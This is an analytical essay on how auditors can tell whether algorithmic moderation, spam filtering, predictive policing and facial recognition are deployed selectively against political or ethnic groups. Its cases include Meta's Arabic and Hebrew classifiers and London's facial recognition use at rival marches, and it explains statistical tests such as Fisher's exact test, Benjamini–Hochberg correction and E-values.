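An accidental feedback loop becomes a choice once someone knows about it and decides to leave it alone. The Markup describes a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers had a version that reduced the gap but was less accurate. The company kept the original, saying the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims, and did not give the study to its police clients. PredPol therefore knowingly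 left the disparity in place, while its clients may not have known about it. In a political case, the auditor should establish when the deployer itself learned of the disparity and what it did next.

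## What content moderation shows

Research on content moderation addresses political selectivity more directly than research on predictive policing, because some of it measures which candidate or party people support. Content moderation also provides one of the few cases in which the press obtained a deployer's settings for two sides of a conflict.

Platforms moderate mostly with classifiers, programs that score each post on how likely it is to break a rule. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is a body of 21 human rights experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had replaced about half of its human moderation with AI by June 2026 and was aiming for more than 90% by the end of the year, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators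 with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).

### Choices before a post is scored

A platform decides which languages and regions get a classifier. It also sets the decision threshold, which can vary by region, and exempts some accounts from automatic action. Meta's "cross-check" programme, for example, gave posts by selected prominent users extra human review before removal.

Exemptions can also apply to particular subjects. The Intercept (2022) obtained instructions in which Meta told moderators to treat graphic images of the war in Ukraine leniently, and found no similar exception for images of Palestinian victims of Israeli violence.

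Finally, platforms have emergency settings. In April 2021, as tension rose over evictions of Palestinian families, Meta made Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location", where it applies stricter rules on veiled threats and calls to bring weapons. It extended this designation to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on 13 May. It also reduced the visibility of every post that users had repeatedly reshared, regardless of topic. Even a setting that ignores topic can burden one side more if that side depends more on resharing to spread its news.

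### Suspensions after the 2020 US election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), the best-known study of political party and platform enforcement, appeared in *Nature* in October 2024. The five researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what these users shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended.

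Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (roughly 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (roughly 200). Conservatives who accused the platform of bias were right that it suspended their side far more often.

But the two groups had also behaved differently. The researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. Because fact-checkers might lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the other group. Seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, covering 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

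The team then simulated politically neutral rules on the users' actual sharing records, and the rules suspended more of the Trump group. The mechanism is simple. If each low-quality link carries the same chance q of suspension, a user who shares n such links is suspended with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this to two hypothetical sides whose members share 5 and 20 such links each.

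| Chance of suspension per link | Side B (5 links) | Side A (20 links) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 2.1 |

The middle row is close to what happened on Twitter, although the rule ignores politics. But a biased rule could produce almost the same figures. If side A's members shared only 10 links each, and each link carried a 2% chance of suspension, twice the rate for side B, the platform would suspend 18.3% of side A's members.

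The study therefore refutes the argument that unequal suspensions prove bias, but, as Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that Twitter was neutral. They did not have Twitter's reasons for each suspension. Sharing a link to an unreliable site did not usually break the rules alone, so their measure is only a proxy for the stated criterion. The nine months also included January 2021, when Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the pro-Trump conspiracy theory QAnon after the attack on the US Capitol. Those removals would widen the gap in suspensions regardless of how many unreliable links the users had shared.

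A more direct test would compare accounts that broke the same rule equally often. The choice of rules matters too, as the choice of offences does in predictive policing. For example, a platform that pursues misinformation but ignores harassment can treat all users alike under both policies and still burden one political side more.

### Which party's posts get Community Notes

Twitter, now called X, has since given its users much of the job of correcting misleading posts through its Community Notes programme. Users propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. X's "bridging" algorithm displays a note only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. The notes are a useful check on the *Nature* study because users choose the posts, rather than the platform's staff or professional fact-checkers.

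Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred the party of each post's author mainly from the accounts the author followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
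| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The overall ratio of 2.3 is the product of the other two. The gap in proposals could arise because more Democrats volunteer to write notes, since contributors tend to challenge the other side's posts. But notes on Republicans' posts were rated helpful more often, the opposite of what would be expected if Democrats were proposing them on weak grounds. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap either, since Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the".

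The size of the gap depends on how one identifies party. Two simpler methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. The bridging algorithm may also treat the parties differently. A note needs support from both sides, so if Democratic raters were more reluctant than Republican raters to endorse criticism of their own party, fewer notes would appear on Democrats' posts. Renault and colleagues show that the pattern is unlikely to come from the number of raters on each side, but such a difference in reluctance could still contribute.

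The result may not apply outside the United States. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that X developed the system in a country where a single left–right scale describes most political disagreement, and that little research has explored how it works elsewhere.

Software has also begun to choose which posts to annotate. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Each account's operator decides which posts it scans, so an AI writer could produce accurate notes but only check one party's posts.

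### Campaign emails in the spam folder

Spam filters raise the same question of whether unequal treatment reflects behaviour or bias. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) subscribed more than 100 new email accounts to messages from presidential, Senate and House candidates. Gmail's spam rate was about 59 percentage points higher for Republican candidates than for Democratic ones. Outlook's rate was about 20 points higher for Democrats, and Yahoo's was about 14 points higher.

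Google replied that its filter responds to signals such as how often users mark a sender's messages as spam, and that it does not consider political affiliation. If Republican campaigns sent more email to people who hadn't asked for it, recipients would mark it as spam more often and a neutral filter would block more of it. The study's accounts had subscribed to the emails, but a filter that learns from all users would still be influenced by other people's complaints when sorting their mail. Gmail's gap also shrank considerably when the researchers simulated users who told the filter which messages they wanted.

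Sender behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because the three services produced opposite results on emails from the same candidates. Their filters must have weighted features of the senders or messages differently. That could happen without anyone at the companies considering party, but the study had no access to the filters' internal workings to check. A paired experiment with identical messages from new senders would separate the effect of wording from that of sender reputation.

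The Republican National Committee complained to the Federal Election Commission that Google's spam filtering was in effect an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, finding that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. It had already allowed Google to test a programme that exempted registered campaigns of any party from spam detection. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. Neither the dismissal nor the warning was based on an audit of how the filter worked.

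### A classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew

In the cases so far, different behaviour could plausibly explain much of the disparity. Meta's moderation of content about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict provides better evidence of uneven deployment, although it concerns language and nationality rather than party.

During the violence of May 2021, users accused Meta of censoring Palestinians. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Its software detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones, and Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user. It more often left up Hebrew posts that broke the rules, which BSR attributed largely to the missing classifier and the recent loss of Hebrew-speaking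 moderators.

In the three-part burden expression, the automatic system's exposure rate for hostile speech in Hebrew was zero. Testing the Arabic classifier on matched posts could not have revealed this, however well the classifier performed.

BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because it had learned from reviewers who did not always understand the dialect. According to an internal Meta document leaked by former employee Frances Haugen and described in EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the company's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

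One of Meta's rules also affected the two populations differently. The company prohibits praise of organizations it designates as dangerous, and its list draws on US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas, which governs Gaza, is on the list, so Palestinians were more likely to break the rule when discussing their own government. The rule made no exception for praising something Hamas did as a government, and the penalties for breaking it were especially heavy.

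Some errors were accidental. A contractor's employee copying terms from a US Treasury list added #AlAqsa to the blocked hashtags, apparently because the list included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results while Israeli police were clashing with protesters there.

BSR found no evidence that Meta or its staff had intended to favour either side, and described the disparities as unintentional bias. It based this conclusion on interviews and documents that Meta supplied, and did not publish the underlying figures. BSR also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so its finding about removals per user adjusts for population but not for conduct. The raw gap in Twitter suspensions has the same weakness. The missing Hebrew classifier does not, because it is a fact about deployment that can be established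 without comparing posts.

### Lower thresholds for Palestinian comments

Meta (2023) marked its work on Hebrew classifiers "complete" in a September progress report. In late October, after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October, the company acknowledged internally that it had not been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the system to work properly. *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (The Intercept, 2023) credits the Wall Street Journal with revealing this. A classifier can therefore exist and be publicly reported as finished without running on the content in dispute.

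The Journal's reporters also found that Meta had changed the threshold for hiding hostile comments. Its software normally hid a comment if it was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. When hateful comments surged after the attack, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% across parts of the region. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, this worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. Meta then lowered the threshold to 25% for Palestinians. In *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell describe objections from Muslim employees, one of whom wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

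The classifier gave each comment hidden only because of the second cut to the threshold a 25% to 40% chance of breaking a rule. If those scores were accurate, between 60% and 75% of these comments broke no rule. The share could have been higher if the scores were less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, as BSR had warned. The Intercept saw hidden comments that consisted only of Palestinian flags, but its reporters could not tell whether the lower threshold was responsible. Meta said it had no special standard for the flag and hid it only in offensive contexts.

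A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company had lowered the threshold to match the results in other regions. This aim is coherent. If, at a threshold of 40%, 1% of the comments still visible in Israel were hateful, compared with 3% in the Palestinian territories, a lower Palestinian threshold could bring both to 1%. Readers in both places would then see hateful comments equally often, but Palestinians who had broken no rule would be more likely to have their comments hidden.

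To check this explanation, an auditor would need Meta's estimates of how many hateful comments remained visible in each region before and after each change. The reviewers who produce those estimates should not be able to see where a comment came from. The explanation is weakest for comments in Hebrew, because Meta was not running a classifier on them and so could not have used one to match results across languages.

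Because Meta confirmed the change, these records establish selective deployment by region more firmly than any statistical test could, but they do not establish that politics was the reason. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published in December 2024, describes leaked messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta replied that a "spike in hateful content" from the territories had made the measure necessary. The messages show that someone at Meta recognized the likely effect, but not that anyone wanted it.

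Meta told the Oversight Board that it had also lowered the threshold for removing graphic content from both Israel and Gaza, in every language. The board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the Gaza hospital. Meta's software removed the video and then automatically rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored it with a warning screen after the board took up the case, and the board ruled that the removal had been wrong. A formally equal threshold can still burden Gaza more if people there have more graphic events to film.

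### What Meta changed later

Meta had not restored the thresholds for graphic content by 11 December 2023. It later told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not give a date. An auditor would need that date to compare the periods before, during and after the measures.

The BSR review also led to other changes. Meta replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organizations with a narrower ban on "glorification", allowed more political discussion of them, and stopped penalizing accounts for some unclear references (Meta, 2024). In November 2024 it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented.

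Meta had not completed some of the measures an auditor would most want. It dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech targets each protected group, which would have helped to compare violation rates. It was also still working on a way to count the posts it removes at governments' request. Without that count, outsiders can't tell how much of a disparity comes from a government's reports and how much from Meta's own software.

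Requests from inside the company raise a similar problem. The Intercept's *Meta’s Israel Policy Chief Tried to Suppress Pro-Palestinian Instagram Posts* (2024) reports that Jordana Cutler, a former Israeli government official, used internal channels to flag posts by Students for Justice in Palestine, a campus protest group. This shows who asked for action in those cases, but testing for selection would also require comparing them with requests from staff responsible for other countries.

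In October 2024, 12 civil society groups wrote to Meta, saying it was still over-moderating content about Palestine and failing to moderate hostile speech in Hebrew, according to ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

In January 2025 Meta also stopped scanning proactively for "less severe" violations and limited its automated detection to matters such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked the company to assess whether this would have uneven effects in countries at war. The effects could be uneven because the software still enforces the terrorism rules that fell most heavily on Palestinians.

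### Tests from outside the platforms

Because platforms seldom release their settings, most auditors have to infer them from what users experience. Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from over 60 countries, but acknowledged that the cases were not necessarily representative. Auditors can use such a collection to identify the kinds of error that occur, but not to estimate how often each side suffers them.

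The BBC compared engagement (comments, reactions and shares) with news organizations' Facebook pages in the year before the October 2023 attack and the year after.

| Pages | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| 20 Palestinian news organizations | −77% |
| 20 Israeli news organizations | +37% |
| 30 Arabic-language news sources based elsewhere | almost +100% |

The third group makes this more informative than comparing the two sides alone, because a general problem with Arabic should have reduced that group's engagement too. If the Palestinian pages had followed the same trend as the other Arabic pages, they would have had almost nine times the engagement they got. But engagement also depends on what the pages posted and whether their readers had electricity and internet access. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected. The figures are a strong reason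 to request the ranking and moderation logs for these pages, but they can't separate Meta's decisions from the effects of the war.

An experiment gives the auditor more control. For The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), reporters tested Instagram with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. They posted photos of soldiers, tanks and destroyed buildings under a new hashtag, along with pictures of dogs, food and scenery. None of the war photos showed casualties or people in distress. After a week, only 6 of the 19 war photos had appeared on the hashtag's page, compared with more than 95% of the other posts.

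This is good evidence that Instagram hid images of war that broke no published rule, and the company declined to explain why. It doesn't show that Instagram favoured a side, because the comparison was between war photos and other photos, not between posts supporting Israel and matched posts supporting the Palestinians. Suppressing war images regardless of side could still burden Palestinian news outlets more. One editor in the West Bank told The Markup that her staff avoided posting pictures of tanks, soldiers and checkpoints because they feared restrictions.

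The most extensive recent audit to compare the parties directly is *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with artificial accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They trained each account by having it watch one party's videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended, about 394,000 videos in total. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than those trained on Democratic videos did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views and other measures of popularity.

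The recommendation model might have learned the skew from how real users behave, or someone at the company might have chosen it. These explanations could not be distinguished using the accounts alone, only with internal records.

Auditors can also use policy changes to look for selective moderation. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an analysis of nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Abusive comments tripled between the six months before Meta relaxed its policies in 2025 and the six months after. An auditor could compare the change for each party's members to test whether the reduced moderation exposed one side to more abuse. The language models that classified the comments were about 79% accurate, so the auditor would first have to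 check that they made similar errors on both sides. Political events in the same months could also have directed more anger at one party.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to explain each moderation decision to the affected user and send a copy of the explanation to a public database. The database opened in September 2023 and is the largest public record of moderation. Each entry gives the platform, the type of restriction, the rule or law behind it, the relevant dates and the countries where it applies. It also shows whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. Platforms can add the language of the post.

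An auditor can use these entries to look for changes in when or where a platform restricts content. If automated restrictions in one country doubled in the fortnight before an election but stayed level in neighbouring countries, the auditor would have reason to ask whether the platform had switched on an emergency setting or lowered a threshold. The database has a category for content that harms civic debate or elections, so the auditor can examine those decisions separately.

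The entries can't show whether the doubling affected only one party. To protect privacy, they leave out the account's identity and the text of the post, so the auditor can't classify either by political side. They also omit the score and the threshold. Posts the platform left up don't appear, whether or not it checked them, so the auditor has no eligible set from which to calculate an exposure rate. The entries would look the same whether a platform removed 1,000 posts from each party or 2,000 from one.

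The entries also depend on the platforms' own reporting. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million records from eight large social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days, with the platforms' transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. A sudden change in the database may therefore reflect a change in how a platform fills in the form.

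To connect a change to a political side, an auditor could follow public political accounts from every party, record which of their posts disappear, and look for matching dates and restriction types in the database. This would miss posts that the platform demoted but left online, as well as posts removed before the auditor's software could copy them, which is a serious gap when classifiers act within seconds. To find the missed posts, the auditor needs data from inside the platform, which EU law gives some researchers a right to request.

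## Deciding whether a disparity is political

London's police have faced accusations of bias from opposite political sides in less than a year. In August 2025 they used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Black Caribbean culture. On 13 September they did not use it at Unite the Kingdom, an anti-immigration rally led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. On 16 May 2026 they used it near another Unite the Kingdom rally, but not at a pro-Palestinian march held the same day to mark Nakba Day, which commemorates the displacement of Palestinians in 1948.

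After the September rally, a member of the public complained to the Metropolitan Police that it used disproportionate resources at Black events. This complaint mainly concerned race, since the Carnival is not a political event. The following May, London Loves Business' *Two-tier policing?* (2026) reported the opposite complaint, that police would scan Robinson's supporters but not the pro-Palestinian marchers. Criticism from both sides does not show that the police were neutral, because they could have favoured one side in September and the other in May.

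### The reasons the police gave

According to Holgate and Farbey, the policy that the High Court examined allows police to use facial recognition at an event only if they expect the public to attend and they have intelligence that indicates a likely threat to public safety. The officer who authorizes the deployment should also consider whether it would particularly affect one group, such as one defined by political opinion.

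In reply to the complaint about September, the Metropolitan Police said there was "no intelligence to suggest individuals would cause a threat to public safety". Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally* reports that the Commissioner, Mark Rowley, gave the same reason. Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition* reports that Rowley also said the force had not used facial recognition at any London protest up to then. A rule that treats protests more cautiously than carnivals would be politically neutral, but protests can take place at public celebrations. Silkie Carlo told the High Court that she had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's coronation because police had announced that they would use facial recognition there.

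Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman explained the May deployment in a Metropolitan Police briefing, *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*. He said police now had intelligence of a likely threat from some people who might attend Unite the Kingdom. The police would put the cameras in the borough of Camden, away from both marches' routes. Sylhet Mirror's *Tens of thousands descend on London for rival protests* (2026) places the cameras at Euston and King's Cross St Pancras stations, where many of Robinson's supporters were likely to arrive.

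An ordinary explanation for the change is that the September rally had turned violent. Protesters attacked police officers, and the force was still looking for more than 50 unidentified suspects. Harman also mentioned football hooligan groups with a history of supporting Robinson's causes. A neutral police force would take all of this into account.

The difference between the two marches in May is harder to assess. Harman said that pro-Palestinian marches had routinely led to arrests for hate offences and for supporting terrorist organizations, and that police had changed the routes of 21 out of 33. Harman also said that both May marches met the legal test for imposing conditions because they risked serious disruption and serious disorder. Police publicly described both marches as risky, but cited intelligence of a threat only when explaining the cameras for one of them. These statements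 are compatible, since some of the disorder could come from the two crowds meeting. But police may have had similar intelligence about the Nakba Day march and judged cameras disproportionate there, or never considered using them.

The arrest figures don't settle the question. Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) reports that police linked 20 arrests to Unite the Kingdom and 12 to the Nakba Day march, and could not link the other 11 to either. London Loves Business gave the expected attendance as up to 50,000 for the first and about 30,000 for the second, or 4 arrests per 10,000 expected attendees at each. But arrests per person are a poor measure of danger. The Metropolitan Police counted 22 arrests from the September rally, at most 2 per 10,000 people, even though there was violence in several places that day. Some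 arrests may also result from the cameras themselves.

### A criterion that only the deployer can see

Suppose a police force uses a system at 6 of side A's 12 marches and 1 of side B's, and says it had intelligence of a threat at exactly those seven. If that is true, every use complied with the policy. But the force could say the same about any other seven marches, so the pattern of use can't show whether it applied the criterion honestly. The hotspot rule is easier to check because police could give an auditor the list of places it produces. But they have a legitimate reason to keep intelligence secret, since it can identify informants.

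Outsiders can check other parts of the policy. The version the High Court considered allowed cameras within about 300 metres of an event, or as near as practicable to its nearest "operational transport access points". The Unite the Kingdom march started on Kingsway, next to Holborn Underground station, and Euston is about a mile away. This doesn't prove that police broke the rule, because they could argue that a main-line station is the relevant access point for people arriving from outside London. A different version may also have applied in May, since the Metropolitan Police had planned to publish updated documents by March 2026.

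An inspector with access to the intelligence could check much more. Officers have to apply for each deployment in writing, so the reasons for the one in May should be on record. The inspector could see whether officers recorded the intelligence before or after they decided to use the cameras, and whether they assessed the Nakba Day march in the same way. Over several years, the inspector could also compare warnings of violence with what happened. If violence followed 60% of the warnings about side B's marches but only 30% of those about side A's, officers may have been issuing warnings about side A on weaker evidence. This comparison is an outcome test, so it can mislead in the same way as other outcome tests.

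### What a handful of marches can prove

In the hypothetical case, the police used the system at six of side A's 12 marches and one of side B's 12. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the seven uses had been spread among the 24 marches at random. There are 346,104 ways to choose seven marches from 24. Side A has six or seven of the chosen marches in 11,880 of those ways, and side B does in another 11,880. The p-value is therefore 23,760 / 346,104, or about 0.07, so the sixfold difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

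A single decision can change the verdict:

| Side A's marches with cameras (of 12) | Side B's marches with cameras (of 12) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.01 |

London provides far less evidence than this. If we count only the two marches in May 2026, police used cameras once, and that use had to fall on one side or the other, so the p-value is 1. Adding earlier marches lowers the p-value to 5.6%, because a single use placed at random among two Unite the Kingdom rallies and 34 pro-Palestinian marches (the 33 in Harman's briefing and Nakba Day) would fall on a Unite the Kingdom rally 2 times in 36. But there had been other Unite the Kingdom rallies, and each one added to the count raises the p-value. The calculation also assumes that police might have used cameras at any of the 36, whereas they say they had never used them at a London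 protest before May.

Testing many deployers would provide more evidence, but also more false alarms. If all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales were neutral, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level could be as high as 89%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each force's p-value must be below about 0.0012. With 12 marches on each side, even eight uses at one side's marches and none at the other's would not meet this standard.

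The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of accusations that are false, rather than the chance of making any false accusation. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.05/43, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor reports every force up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values were 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0031 and 0.0045, the auditor would report all four forces under this method but only the first under Bonferroni.

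Without correction, many of the accused forces could be innocent. Suppose 5 of the 43 forces are biased and the test detects half of them. On average, the auditor would correctly identify 2.5 forces and could wrongly accuse another 1.9 (5% of the 38 unbiased forces), so more than two-fifths of the accusations would be false.

### How strong a hidden reason would have to be

A larger sample reduces the role of chance but does nothing about a legitimate reason that the auditor can't see. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a reason would have to be to explain the disparity. Suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common among side A's events as among side B's, and the deployer is *d* times as likely to use the system where the factor is present. The largest ratio between the sides that this factor could produce by itself is

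a × d / (a + d − 1)

In the first section's example, police used the system at 40 of side A's 100 events and 10 of side B's, a ratio of 4. If *a* and *d* are equal, both have to be at least 7.5 to explain this ratio. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding call this number the E-value. Sampling error weakens the result, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio goes down to about 2.1, which a hidden factor with *a* and *d* of 3.7 could explain. For the split of six marches to one, the interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no disparity, so no hidden factor is needed to explain the split.

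A high E-value can be falsely reassuring when the hidden factor is the deployer's own criterion. If police use cameras only when they have intelligence of a threat, *d* is infinite and the formula reduces to *a*. If they had such intelligence about 40% of side A's events and 10% of side B's, *a* would be 4, which would fully explain the fourfold disparity.

The auditor should therefore ask whether the police could really have had intelligence of a threat four times as often for one side's marches as for the other's. Injuries, weapons seizures and assaults on officers at past marches give some indication. If violence had been only 1.5 times as common at side A's marches, the police would have to explain why they had warnings about side A four times as often.

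### Six explanations for the same disparity

The table lists the main explanations in the order an auditor might consider them.

| Explanation | How it could arise at protests | Evidence that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Different conduct | One side's marches have been more violent | Injuries and offences per march, preferably from hospitals or other independent sources |
| Different risk | Police expect more violence from one side | Dated threat assessments for both sides, compared with what happened |
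| Convenience | One side's supporters arrive through a few stations, where a van can scan most of them | How police treat football fans, or the other side's supporters, when they arrive the same way |
| Feedback | Cameras at one rally find suspects, which police cite as a reason to scan the next | The same decision reassessed without what earlier deployments found |
| Chance | A few decisions happen to fall on one side | More events, with the test chosen in advance |
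| Political intent | Someone wants to burden one side | Orders, messages, or different decisions on matching facts |

Marchers' conduct is easy to confuse with the risk they posed beforehand. Police have to decide whether to deploy cameras before a march starts, so they can reasonably deploy them at one that turns out to be peaceful. But they may also overestimate the danger from people they dislike. Controlling for their risk assessments would then hide the bias, as controlling for past arrests can.

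Several explanations can be true at once. Suppose police had good reason to scan twice as many of side A's marches as side B's, but scanned four times as many. The auditor then has to explain only the remaining factor of two.

Ruling out the first five explanations does not prove the sixth, because the list could be incomplete. Deployment can also be politically selective without political intent. If officers overestimate the danger from one movement out of habit, its supporters still bear an unjustified burden.

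### Orders, testimony and red codes

Direct evidence of a decision can establish intent without any of these calculations. In 2022, several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' deposits, and some customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. China's Covid health apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code barred its holder from public transport and most buildings. Depositors' health codes turned red when they scanned a Zhengzhou code, although they had no known exposure to the virus.

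That June, Zhengzhou's Communist Party disciplinary body reported that officials had given red health codes to 1,317 depositors without authority. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a copy of a local code sent to them, so local infection could not explain their red codes. It named the two officials who made the decision and punished them, along with three people who carried it out. The depositors wanted their savings back and were not supporting a rival party, so officials selected them for protest activity, not party affiliation.

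The software identified depositors when they scanned a code and displayed the red code, which made checkpoints turn them away. People decided whom to target, and there is no indication that a predictive model selected anyone. An audit of the app's rules for assessing infection risk would have missed the abuse because officials had bypassed those rules.

Court testimony provided the direct evidence in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case brought by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association. In September 2025, Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled that US officials had targeted non-citizens for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech, in order to deter others. A senior homeland security official had testified that analysts reviewed more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles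 people it accuses of hostility to Israel. The analysts wrote reports on a small fraction of these people, and a report could lead the State Department to revoke the person's visa.

Axios had reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts, but the ruling did not depend on a finding that AI had chosen the targets. According to the testimony, most of the names came from a website, and human analysts researched them. The list was unlikely to include people on the other side of the debate, even if the analysts applied the same standards to every name on it.

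Neither case provides an exposure rate. The Zhengzhou report gives the number of people affected, but not how many depositors planned to protest. The testimony in *AAUP v. Rubio* describes how officials selected people, but not what share of each political side they selected.

### What courts require

US courts have occasionally inferred intent from numbers alone. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court considered a San Francisco ordinance that required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. The city refused Yick Wo and about 200 other Chinese applicants, but allowed some 80 people who were not Chinese to run laundries under similar conditions. The Court held that officials had applied a neutral law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The case concerned race and nationality, and its evidence was unusually complete because everyone had applied for the same permission,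 which made the refusals visible.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles argued that prosecutors had selected them because of their race. They presented a list of 24 similar cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with Black defendants. The Supreme Court ruled that the list did not entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. To win such a case, a defendant has to prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose.

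The 24 cases lacked a benchmark for the share of eligible defendants who were Black. The Court noted that more than 90% of people sentenced for federal crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. If 90% of eligible defendants were Black, a neutral selection of 24 would include only Black defendants about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). But people are sentenced only after prosecutors charge them, so the 90% figure could itself reflect the alleged bias.

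*Armstrong* creates a circular problem for defendants, who may need the government's records to find the comparable cases that would entitle them to those records. Several federal appeals courts have since required less evidence before ordering disclosure when the claim concerns police or investigators instead of prosecutors. An auditor of AI deployment can sometimes avoid the problem by using public registers and records requests.

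The Supreme Court considered political selection more directly in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. Most of them were therefore vocal opponents of the draft. The Court upheld the policy because David Wayte had shown only that the government knew it would fall mainly on protesters, not that the government selected him because of his protest. A police force that used an AI system only on people named in public complaints could make a similar defense, even if nearly all the complaints concerned one political side.

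The European Court of Human Rights can put more weight on effects. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about the placement of Roma children in special schools, it accepted statistics as initial evidence of indirect discrimination and required the government to justify the disparity. That case concerned ethnicity, but the European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits discrimination based on political opinion.

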